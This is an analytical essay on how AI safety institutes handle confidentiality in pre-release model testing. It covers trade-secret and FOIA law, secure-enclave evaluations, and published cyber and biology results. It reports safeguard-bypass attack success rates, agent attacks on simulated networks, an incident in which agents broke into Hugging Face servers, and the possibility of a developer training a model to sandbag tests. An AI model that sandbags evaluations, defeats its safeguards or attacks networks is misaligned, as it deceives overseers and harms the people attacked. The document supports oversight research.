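A developer's most valuable secret is usually the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. An institute can publish a success rate without revealing them. Other details are harder to separate from the result. If a report explains that a model failed because of how the company trained it, competitors may learn something useful.

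Institutes need to keep their test questions secret because a model that has trained on them may score well by having learned the answers, a problem known as contamination. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do well on a capability test, or to do badly if it wanted the model to look harmless. The institute can still publish its scores and describe the type and difficulty of the tasks, as long as it withholds the questions so it can use them on the next model.

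Withholding dangerous findings is more likely to bias public estimates, because an institute has most reason to withhold the most dangerous ones. Suppose it measures success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80% on five attack tasks, an average of 40%. If the institute leaves out the two highest because the methods would help attackers, anyone averaging the published figures gets 20%. Publishing all five rates without the methods would avoid the error. In some cases, though, the rate itself could be a hazard, because an attacker could learn from it which model to use and for what.

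The government classifies information when it judges that releasing it would damage national security. The June 2026 order called for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", the models to which the new framework applies. An outsider may therefore know a model's score on a public test without knowing what level of capability concerns the government. NIST also expects the renamed American centre to evaluate models with the Defense Department and the intelligence community, whose contributions may be classified even if a model's score is not.

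Governments can also withhold unclassified work. In June 2026, CAISI was told to stop publishing. The White House also refused to release the review framework, and the official who declined to describe it said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Governments can make such decisions without expecting publication to cause harm, so it is harder to predict from the material itself what they will withhold, and readers cannot tell whether the missing results were alarming or unremarkable.

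### What American law protects

American law distinguishes between information an agency publishes voluntarily and information it releases on request. The Trade Secrets Act restricts voluntary publication. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets, or certain information about its processes and operations, without legal authority commits a crime punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and also loses their job. The Act covers what officials learn from their own agency's examinations as well as what companies hand over, so it could plausibly apply to a CAISI tester's observations of how an unreleased model works. The Act is largely no longer an obstacle if the developer agrees to publication.

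The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A confidentiality clause in an access agreement would be such an assurance. Agencies generally have to notify a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the company can object and go to court.

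On its own, Exemption 4 allows an agency to refuse a request but does not forbid publication. But courts have read the Trade Secrets Act as covering at least as much as the exemption, so if a developer's information falls under Exemption 4, CAISI usually cannot publish it voluntarily without other legal authority.

These rules do not clearly cover test scores, because CAISI produces the scores itself and does not obtain them from the developer in the ordinary sense. The exemption could still apply if a score revealed something the company had supplied in confidence, such as the abilities of an unannounced product. Withholding only a success rate on a government test would be harder to justify once the model was on sale.

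The law on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) would fill this gap if it applied. A CRADA is a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it receives from the partner. It may also protect the results of the joint work for up to five years, including by exempting them from FOIA, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them.

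The five-year rule may not apply to any of NIST's agreements with AI developers, because NIST has not described them as CRADAs. It called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding and did not state the legal form of the 2026 agreements. If the rule did apply, it would strongly protect a company worried about an embarrassing score.

The government can still classify a result. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, whether the information came from a company or from the government's own tests.

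### What British law protects

AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it. Several of the Act's exemptions could cover information about a test of an unreleased model, and they differ in how much the department must weigh the public interest.

Section 41 protects information that a public authority obtained from someone else, if disclosure would be a breach of confidence for which that person or another could sue. It could apply to a developer's training details or internal tests. The Act imposes no separate public interest test for this exemption, but a court considers the public interest when deciding whether a breach of confidence claim would succeed. As in the US, the words "obtained from" make it doubtful that the exemption covers a score AISI measured itself.

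Section 43 fits such a score better. It protects trade secrets and any information whose release would, or would be likely to, harm someone's commercial interests, whoever produced it. The department can rely on this exemption only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A finding that a popular model helps people attack hospitals would damage its developer's sales, but the public interest in telling hospitals would be strong.

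Section 24 covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security, and it requires the same balancing. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence of the need. Section 23 is stricter because it protects information that came from, or relates to, GCHQ and other security bodies, and it requires no balancing. This matters for AISI's cyber work because one of its main partners, the National Cyber Security Centre, is part of GCHQ.

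Two decisions by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which rules on complaints under the Act, involved AISI's former parent department. In November 2025, in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), the commissioner rejected a complaint about the use of section 24 to withhold information about the 2024 general election. In December 2025, in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the commissioner rejected a complaint about records of ministerial meetings with Amazon. The department had relied on section 43 and on section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The department can therefore defend its use of these exemptions successfully, but neither case involved a test of an AI model, and the decisions do not settle how the commissioner would treat a request for AISI's scores.

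The exemptions allow a department to refuse a request, but they do not stop it from choosing to publish the same material. A duty to stay silent must instead come from a contract, the general law of confidence, or the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes certain damaging disclosures about security, intelligence, defence and international relations a crime. A tester at AISI could therefore be prosecuted for leaking intelligence, while misusing a developer's confidential information would more often lead to a civil claim.

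### Whether confidentiality is worth its cost

The best argument for confidentiality is that the institutes depend on it for access. Neither AISI nor CAISI can demand a model, whereas the EU has a legal right to access, with its own secrecy rules. A developer that expects a leak can send a weaker version or nothing. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in the outside testing of AI systems, puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and notes that developers may restrict access to the weights even among their own staff. Theft of a model with its safeguards removed would be worse than theft of the ordinary version, because the thief would not have to defeat its refusals.

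I find this argument convincing for weights and dangerous technical details. The case for withholding general findings is less clear, since nobody appears to have measured how much more developers share as a result. Companies have other reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and good relations with governments that may regulate them or buy from them.

The main drawback of confidentiality is that outside researchers cannot check the results. If an institute reports that a model completed 30% of an attack but does not describe the test conditions, the score could reflect a weak model or a weak test. A scoring mistake could also go unnoticed for years because outside researchers cannot rerun the test.

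An institute that depends on a developer for early access to its next model has a reason to describe the current one gently. It may not do so, but readers cannot judge this without knowing who saw the draft report and what changed. Readers also cannot tell why a report is missing. The institute could have found nothing, run out of time, deferred to the developer or obeyed an instruction.

Protect Democracy makes a similar case about the American review framework. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies outside the programme cannot know why the government excluded them. Independent testers cannot tell whether the government's review covers a danger they are studying, so they may duplicate its work or leave a gap.

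Protect Democracy contrasts this with the response to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About six weeks later, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. On the same day, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. A developer and outside testers can evidently publish detailed accounts of a dangerous event quickly. But OpenAI invited the reviewers in after the attack was already public, so the case is weaker evidence of what can be published about routine tests of unreleased models.

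The arguments for secrecy hardly apply to the terms of the agreements. Publishing a clause that gives a developer ten days to comment on a draft, for example, would not reveal a trade secret, compromise a test or help an attacker. It would also let readers judge how independent the report was. In each report, an institute could state whether the developer had asked for changes and whether the institute had withheld any results, and give the reason for each omission. Readers could then widen or shift their estimates of misuse risk to account for the results they could not see.

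### Testing with both sides' data kept private

Some of the conflict arises because one side normally has to reveal its secrets to the other. If the institute sends its questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see them. If the developer sends the model to the institute, it risks losing control of the weights. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce these risks, but each side still has to trust the other.

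CAISI is looking for a technical solution with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for private computation. The two signed a CRADA in March 2026, the only CAISI agreement discussed here that NIST has called a CRADA. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will study ways to test AI systems when the models, data or test questions have to stay confidential because of intellectual property, data protection or national security. One application NIST mentions is measuring gains in workers' productivity. It does not mention misuse tests, and it has not said that developers will let CAISI use such methods on unreleased models.

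OpenMined's software, PySyft, can run a test inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. OpenMined tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from AISI. As Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe it, the process went as follows:

1. Each side put its confidential material on its own server, along with a fake version that had the same format.
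2. A researcher wrote the test using only the fake versions, then submitted the code with rules on how it could use the real material and who would receive the results.
3. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. They could also check the enclave through attestation, in which the hardware uses a secret key to sign a record of the software running on it, and an outside service verifies the signature.
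4. Both servers sent their material to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the agreed code, released the results to the authorised researcher and shut down, removing what remained.

Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent almost all the rest agreeing on what the computer should do.

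The pilot was deliberately small. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret ones, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. The researcher could see the model's architecture (its basic design), which a developer would want to hide in a real test. Trask and colleagues warned that in a larger system, the timing of signals between chips might leak information about the model.

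A test with real confidential assets followed in August 2026, when Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot had not protected any such assets. In Google DeepMind's account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest that the method will be particularly useful for cyber security tests and for government bodies. But this was not a pre-deployment test, because Google had released the model, a small one, the year before.

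If the technology works at full scale, it could largely remove the need to choose between exposing the weights and exposing the questions. A developer might be more willing to lend a model with its safeguards removed if nobody could copy it, and an institute could use classified questions without showing them to the developer. Attestation might also let an institute prove to outsiders that particular code had produced a published score on a particular model, without releasing the code or the model. Outsiders would still have to trust the hardware and take the institute's word that the hidden questions measured what it claimed.

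The method suits a fixed list of questions better than the hands-on testing that often shows what a model can do. An expert who probes a model keeps changing the approach in response to its answers, but the pilot required both sides to approve the code in advance. A long attack on a cyber range would also need far more computing power and many connected machines. Developers and institutes could write broader rules to permit this, but broader rules would create more chances for information to leak.

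An enclave also does not control what happens to a result once it leaves the enclave. If the score shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, the institute still has the same reason to withhold it, and the enclave does not protect against a minister's instruction. The rules on who receives the results could give the developer a veto over their release, so outsiders would need to see those rules as much as the access agreements.

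## The first published pre-release tests, 2024 and 2025

UK AISI published its first test results in May 2024. They covered five large language models, tested in April, that the public could already use, so they were not pre-release results. AISI had also tested at least one unreleased model by then. Its *Fourth progress report* mentions that test, which the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, but does not name the model or give any scores.

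### Five models under colour names

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* calls the five models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and describes them only as models that major laboratories had released. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders also did not know whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system or file. The best models solved more than half of the 83 challenges written for high-school students but made almost no progress on most of the 12 written for university students. AISI also asked the models over 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions. Most answered about as well as people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. When run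 as agents that could use software tools to work through a task, Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the jobs that would take a human expert less than an hour and none of the longer ones.

AISI tested the safeguards of four models with simple attacks of its own. Under these attacks, every model complied at least once in five tries with almost every harmful request, and the attacks barely reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects.

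The missing names made little difference to readers of the safeguard results, because a weakness that all four models shared was probably common at the time. The names mattered more where the models differed. Green complied with up to 28% of AISI's own harmful requests without any attack, and a company using Green had no way to know it. A researcher could not look up Purple's release date, compare its scores with its system card or check whether the next version was better. However, AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

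The colours at least stayed the same from test to test, so a reader could see that Purple, one of the two best agents, also beat the human experts on one type of advanced biology question.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and CAISI named the models in their next two reports. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both reports cover biology, cyber security, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet report also covers safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and both sent their first findings to the developer before the model's release. They published the Sonnet report about four weeks after the model's release and the o1 report 13 days after.

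US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI (2024) had "a limited period of access" to a pre-release version of Sonnet, but did not say how many days. They tried the model on practice tasks, fixed faults in their set-up and then ran the full tests. Their list of evaluated models does not include a version of Sonnet with its refusals removed.

In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again said only that the testing period was limited. This time the model lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, which should have made its abilities easier to measure, but it had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adapted their agent software to help it recover from errors and reran all the tests, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. AISI said it did not have enough time to find the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

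UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* had already set out what a good test would need. AISI wanted a version of each model that does not refuse, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further for particular tasks (fine-tuning). It also wanted regular technical discussions with the developer and the results of the developer's internal tests. Quick automated tests would take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and the deepest tests, with experts or human volunteers, would take several weeks. To save time, AISI wrote its methods and draft reports before a model arrived. Judging by the published descriptions, neither joint test met all of these conditions.

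AISI's test of the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in June 2024, may have been even shallower. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers from Anthropic's silence about any deeper access that AISI had only minimal access. That is a guess, but the post also raises a reasonable wider concern that users with more time and newer techniques may later find dangerous abilities that such a test missed.

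### The scores

The table shows the main cyber and software results. The cyber figures are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, and the others are averages over attempts. AISI sorted its 47 cyber tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. MLAgentBench tests whether an agent can improve a machine-learning program, and 100% is the best human result. Where a cell has two figures, the report's summary and its detailed results differ.

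| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber, technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| AISI cyber, apprentice | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| CAISI, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| CAISI, MLAgentBench | 57% | 46% or 48% | 48% | 49% |
| AISI software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| AISI general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

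Many of these differences amount to only a few tasks. Sonnet's lead of 36% to 29% at apprentice level is a difference of one task, five out of 14 against four. With so few tasks, the standard error on a score of 36% is about 13 percentage points. o1 made the clearest gain in cyber, solving 18 of the 40 Cybench tasks, while the best earlier models solved 14. The three tasks that only o1 solved were all about cryptography, so solving them is little evidence of skill at phishing or moving through a company's network.

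The upgraded Sonnet's scores changed between the two reports. Its apprentice-level score rose from 36% in November to 46% in December, when AISI counted 13 tasks instead of 14. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49% after CAISI changed the limits on each attempt. That drop is almost as large as its lead over earlier models in the first report. An outsider who used either score in a risk model would need to allow for differences in test design as well as the published error bars.

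Some of the most useful evidence came from AISI staff working alongside Sonnet on tasks it had failed alone. In one apprentice-level task, staff gave Sonnet the correct strategy and part of the code, but it still could not write a working exploit. In another, it correctly planned how to redirect a victim's web traffic but could not carry out the plan, even with help. This kind of test comes closer to measuring uplift than an automatic score does, because it shows which parts of an attack a person would still have to do. However, it covered only three tasks and had no comparison group working without the model.

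For o1, cyber experts from CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the model might do in real operations. The report has no section on their conclusions, which would have been more valuable to outsiders than another Cybench score.

These results are now old. AI could solve 55% of the Cybench tasks by October 2025, according to the figures Murray and colleagues used. AISI has since moved on to testing models on whole simulated networks.

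### What the institutes left out, and their warnings

Both reports contain the same sentence about biology, without giving a reason: "UK AISI is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time." In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, explained more generally that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. AISI had by then evaluated 16 models, most of which seem never to have had a public report of their own.

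The published biology results are therefore all American. CAISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences and about as well at reading tables. It did much worse than them on laboratory protocols, scientific figures and cloning (copying and recombining pieces of DNA). The results for o1 were broadly similar, but it did slightly worse than the experts on sequences, and it matched them on cloning when CAISI took its most frequent answer from 20 attempts. When CAISI made some of the sequence questions open-ended, the models' scores generally fell, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had been helping them.

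None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons, as CAISI stated in the Sonnet report. In the o1 report, CAISI said it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities might translate into real-world risk. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* took the Sonnet results as evidence of significant shortcomings in both biology and safeguards. The safeguard results support that conclusion, but the biology results mostly show competence at ordinary laboratory work. AISI may have had evidence about knowledge of biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether it was reassuring.

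The institutes warned that nobody should treat the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release, that the findings were preliminary and partial, and that the comparisons between models were not reliable guides to ability. They had spent far less on each task than a human would have cost, so real users with bigger budgets might achieve more. They also said that judging the "magnitude and probability of risks" would require considering many factors they had not examined. AISI likewise wrote in its early lessons that it could not turn test results into risk assessments without detailed risk modelling, which often needs highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

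### Whether later tests were reported as fully

It is unclear whether the institutes have reported any later pre-release test in as much detail across several subjects. In the few months after the o1 evaluation of 18 December 2024, UK AISI's website posts covered strategy, research grants and its research agenda. The institutes continued testing. AISI's 2026 cyber results again name individual models, but they mostly cover a single type of misuse.

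For some later tests, the public account came from the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tried to defeat its classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. They found a range of weaknesses and helped the company fix them. This is good evidence that the access was useful to Anthropic, but a company chooses which of its weaknesses to describe and usually describes them after fixing them.

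### The Frontier AI Trends Report and the cost of pooling

In December 2025, AISI summarized two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report. The report drew on tests of more than 30 models and covered cyber security, software, chemistry, biology and safeguards. AISI mostly reported the results as averages and trends and did not name the models behind them.

When AISI pools results, it avoids publishing a poor score beside a developer's name and avoids telling attackers which model would help them most. Pooling may also let AISI use results that it could not have published separately.

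The Trends Report also has a statistical advantage, because a lucky result on one task affects a trend across 30 models much less than a comparison of two. It is probably more useful than the two joint reports to an outsider who wants to know how fast AI is improving at cyber attacks, or what next year's models might be able to do.

An outsider who needs a figure for one model is worse off. Suppose four models succeed at an attack 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% of the time. The average is 30%, but an attacker who is free to choose will use the fourth model, so the estimate should start from 60%.

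A further problem arises when a risk model multiplies two pooled figures. In the formula for expected harm, the share of attempts that get past safeguards and the added chance of success have to belong to the same model. Take two invented models with equal numbers of users:

| | Attempts that get past safeguards | Added chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10 points | 0.5 points |
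| Model B | 90% | 2 points | 1.8 points |
| True average | | | 1.15 points |
| Product of the pooled averages | 47.5% | 6 points | 2.85 points |

The pooled figures make the risk look about two and a half times as large as it is, because the more capable model is better protected. If that model were less well protected than the other, the pooled figures would understate the risk. AISI could avoid this while keeping the models anonymous by giving each model a single code for all its tests, as it did with colours in May 2024. Some readers might then identify the models, especially where AISI had used public tests that they could repeat.

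### What the reports added to public evidence

An outsider could have produced many of the scores in the joint reports, because Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench are public and both models were publicly available by the time the reports came out. The early access helped the developers, who received findings before release, and presumably the two governments, but it gave the public no earlier warning.

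The system cards did not supply the missing information. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test and a separate assessment by METR, and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the institutes' evaluations are "not included in this report". The institutes published nothing on o1's safeguards, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of how well the model resisted attempts to bypass them.

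The reports added independence and some tests that outsiders could not run. AISI had kept 32 of its 47 cyber tasks private, which reduced the risk that a model's training data included the answers. Sonnet did slightly worse on these than on the public tasks, possibly because it had been trained on some of the public answers, but AISI thought the numbers were too small to be sure. AISI's overall conclusions did not appear to depend on such leaks, a reassurance that readers cannot get from a developer's own score on a public benchmark.

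Of the published results, those on Sonnet's safeguards gave outsiders the most information about a term in the risk formula. AISI reused an attack it had tuned on the previous Sonnet, without adapting it to the new model. The new model complied with 78% of a selection of harmful requests on the first try and 98% within five tries. The attack hardly affected the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, so an attacker would have lost little by using it. Murray and colleagues later assumed in their cyber models that determined attackers could get full use of an AI system, and these results support that assumption for a leading model in late 2024. The figures cannot be applied to models with the newer classifiers.

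## The UK institute's cyber tests of 2026

By spring 2026, AISI was testing named models on whole simulated networks, called cyber ranges, as well as on short puzzles like those in the joint reports of 2024. A range is closer to a real attack than a puzzle is, because the model has to move from machine to machine and use information it found hours earlier. AISI published range results in April, May and December, and these are the fullest public record of what an institute with inside access can measure.

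### "The Last Ones"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking control of all of it, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test does not cover breaking in from outside. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

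In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It failed on "Cooling Tower", but this is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment because it got stuck in that range's ordinary office computers.

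OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete "The Last Ones", also in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The increase from three to six successes could be partly luck, although the first completion of "Cooling Tower" also suggests a stronger model.

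The scores also depend on the computing budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that a model reads or writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven earlier models on the same two ranges, found that performance rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, with no plateau. An attacker with a larger budget would probably get further than AISI's figures indicate.

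The range was also easier than a real network because it had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests because the best models may soon complete every undefended range.

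### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Two ranges are too few to reveal a trend, so AISI estimates how fast models are improving with a larger set of narrow tasks, such as taking a program apart to find a weakness or breaking into a website. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It runs each model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this 80% time horizon was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

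Researchers usually calculate a time horizon by fitting a curve that falls as tasks get longer. A common form is:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ t₅₀)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, t₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. Setting p to 0.8 gives t₈₀ = t₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/b). If b is 1 and a model succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks, its 80% horizon is one hour.

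The method needs tasks that the model often fails, because otherwise it cannot show where the curve begins to fall. By May 2026 AISI had almost run out of such tasks. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and it completed the sixth when AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which is one-fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, but acknowledges that it makes the new ones look weaker than they are. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

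AISI summarises the trend as a doubling time, d. If the best model's horizon is h₀ today, then after m months it will be:

h = h₀ × 2^(m ÷ d)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time d at eight months. In February 2026 it estimated d at 4.7 months, using models released since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (which write out their working before they answer) appeared. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

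Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would have to double five times to reach about eight and a half hours, which would take almost two years at the February rate and more than three at the November rate. Yet Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six tasks of eight hours or more. This comparison exaggerates the jump if Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best models of its time, and six tasks is a small sample, but the gap is too wide for these two problems to explain fully.

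### "Zero Energy"

AISI had written in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's defences. The results came out on 1 December 2026.

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes its network as having three separate Windows domains, for business, computer management and research. The network's protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model started on a computer with ordinary security-testing tools and no login for the company's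 network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research systems' main administrator. An attacker can reuse such a password as a credential in its scrambled form.

The biggest change from "The Last Ones" was that AISI planted no route to the goal, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

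| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

All three are OpenAI models. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably above about 78%.

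Several headlines gave a much shorter time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run, which took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much, is the better figure for a risk model.

The cyber risk models by Murray and colleagues, described earlier, included attackers with about $10,000 to spend, enough for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. Computing costs would hardly limit the number of attempts, provided the attackers could get into a network and past the model's safeguards.

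AISI attached many caveats to the result. Some suggest that it overstates the risk, others that it understates it, and the effect of several depends on the network under attack.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on an estimate for real attacks |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Too high for users of the public model |
| No security team, and no person or AI responding to alarms | Too high where a company has a capable team |
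| A Windows feature that isolates stored credentials switched off, for technical reasons | Too high where companies use it |
| Software updates only from before September 2026 | Too high where companies update quickly |
| A router fault gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended | Too high for attackers outside the network |
| Narrow goal: one administrator's scrambled password | Too high for a full attack, which also has to steal or damage something |
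| Small network, entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services | Unclear |
| No real users and no neglected old systems | Probably too low, since attackers can deceive users and exploit old systems |
| Internet off, simple agent software, limited budget, no human helping the model | Too low |

The router fault matters most because it let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The result is therefore evidence about what happens after an attacker gets in. AISI plans to strengthen isolation in the next version and to test separate starting positions outside and inside the network.

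AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the uplift term of the risk formula remains unknown. A skilled team might have broken into the same network without AI, in which case the model would save the team time and money more than it would raise its chance of success. An unskilled person would gain far more if they could run the model without its safeguards.

The Jakarta Post reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the models' ability on a network like Zero Energy, because better software and larger budgets could only help them. It does not apply to misuse risk, because six of the nine conditions in the table would lower an estimate of that risk.

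### Forecasts that were too slow

Before the tests, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told the Guardian, according to Engadget. But a model solved the range the first time AISI used it.

This mistake happened more than once. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI acknowledged progress in 2026 had outrun its forecasts, even though it had kept revising them upwards. A forecaster whose estimates are still too low after several upward revisions is probably giving too much weight to the old trend.

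AISI had said in May that its fitted curve was not a prediction, and had warned that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. But a government needs a forecast to decide how soon hospitals must improve their defences, and a trend line is the obvious basis for one.

Early access does little to help AISI predict what the next model will be able to do. AISI can measure a model some weeks before the public can use it, but the next one may not exist yet. Knowing a developer's training plans might help more, but AISI knows only part of them. Outside forecasters did no better. Mythos Preview also scored far above the trend line that the research organisation Epoch AI had drawn through public scores, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had underestimated how fast AI would progress in virology.

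In December, AISI said that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. This claim is limited because Zero Energy cannot measure a rate of progress. It shows only whether a model can solve it, and AISI had tried only three models, all from one developer. AISI plans to test models from other companies, but it will need their cooperation. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld cooperation for its latest model.

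### Comparison with public measures

METR publishes time horizons for software engineering, a broader skill than cyber. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own February figure of 4.7 months for cyber. The two sets of tasks used different human baselines, so the similar rates are good evidence that the February figure was not peculiar to AISI's tasks.

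Mythos Preview broke the trend in AISI's data, but adding it to METR's data shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. The jump may have been larger in cyber than in general software work. METR also covers a slightly different selection of models, and neither set of tasks reliably measures models that can complete nearly all of them.

Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen sets of cyber tests. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), it estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Within two months of AISI's first report on Mythos Preview, outsiders had therefore reached AISI's main conclusion that both models were above the trend.

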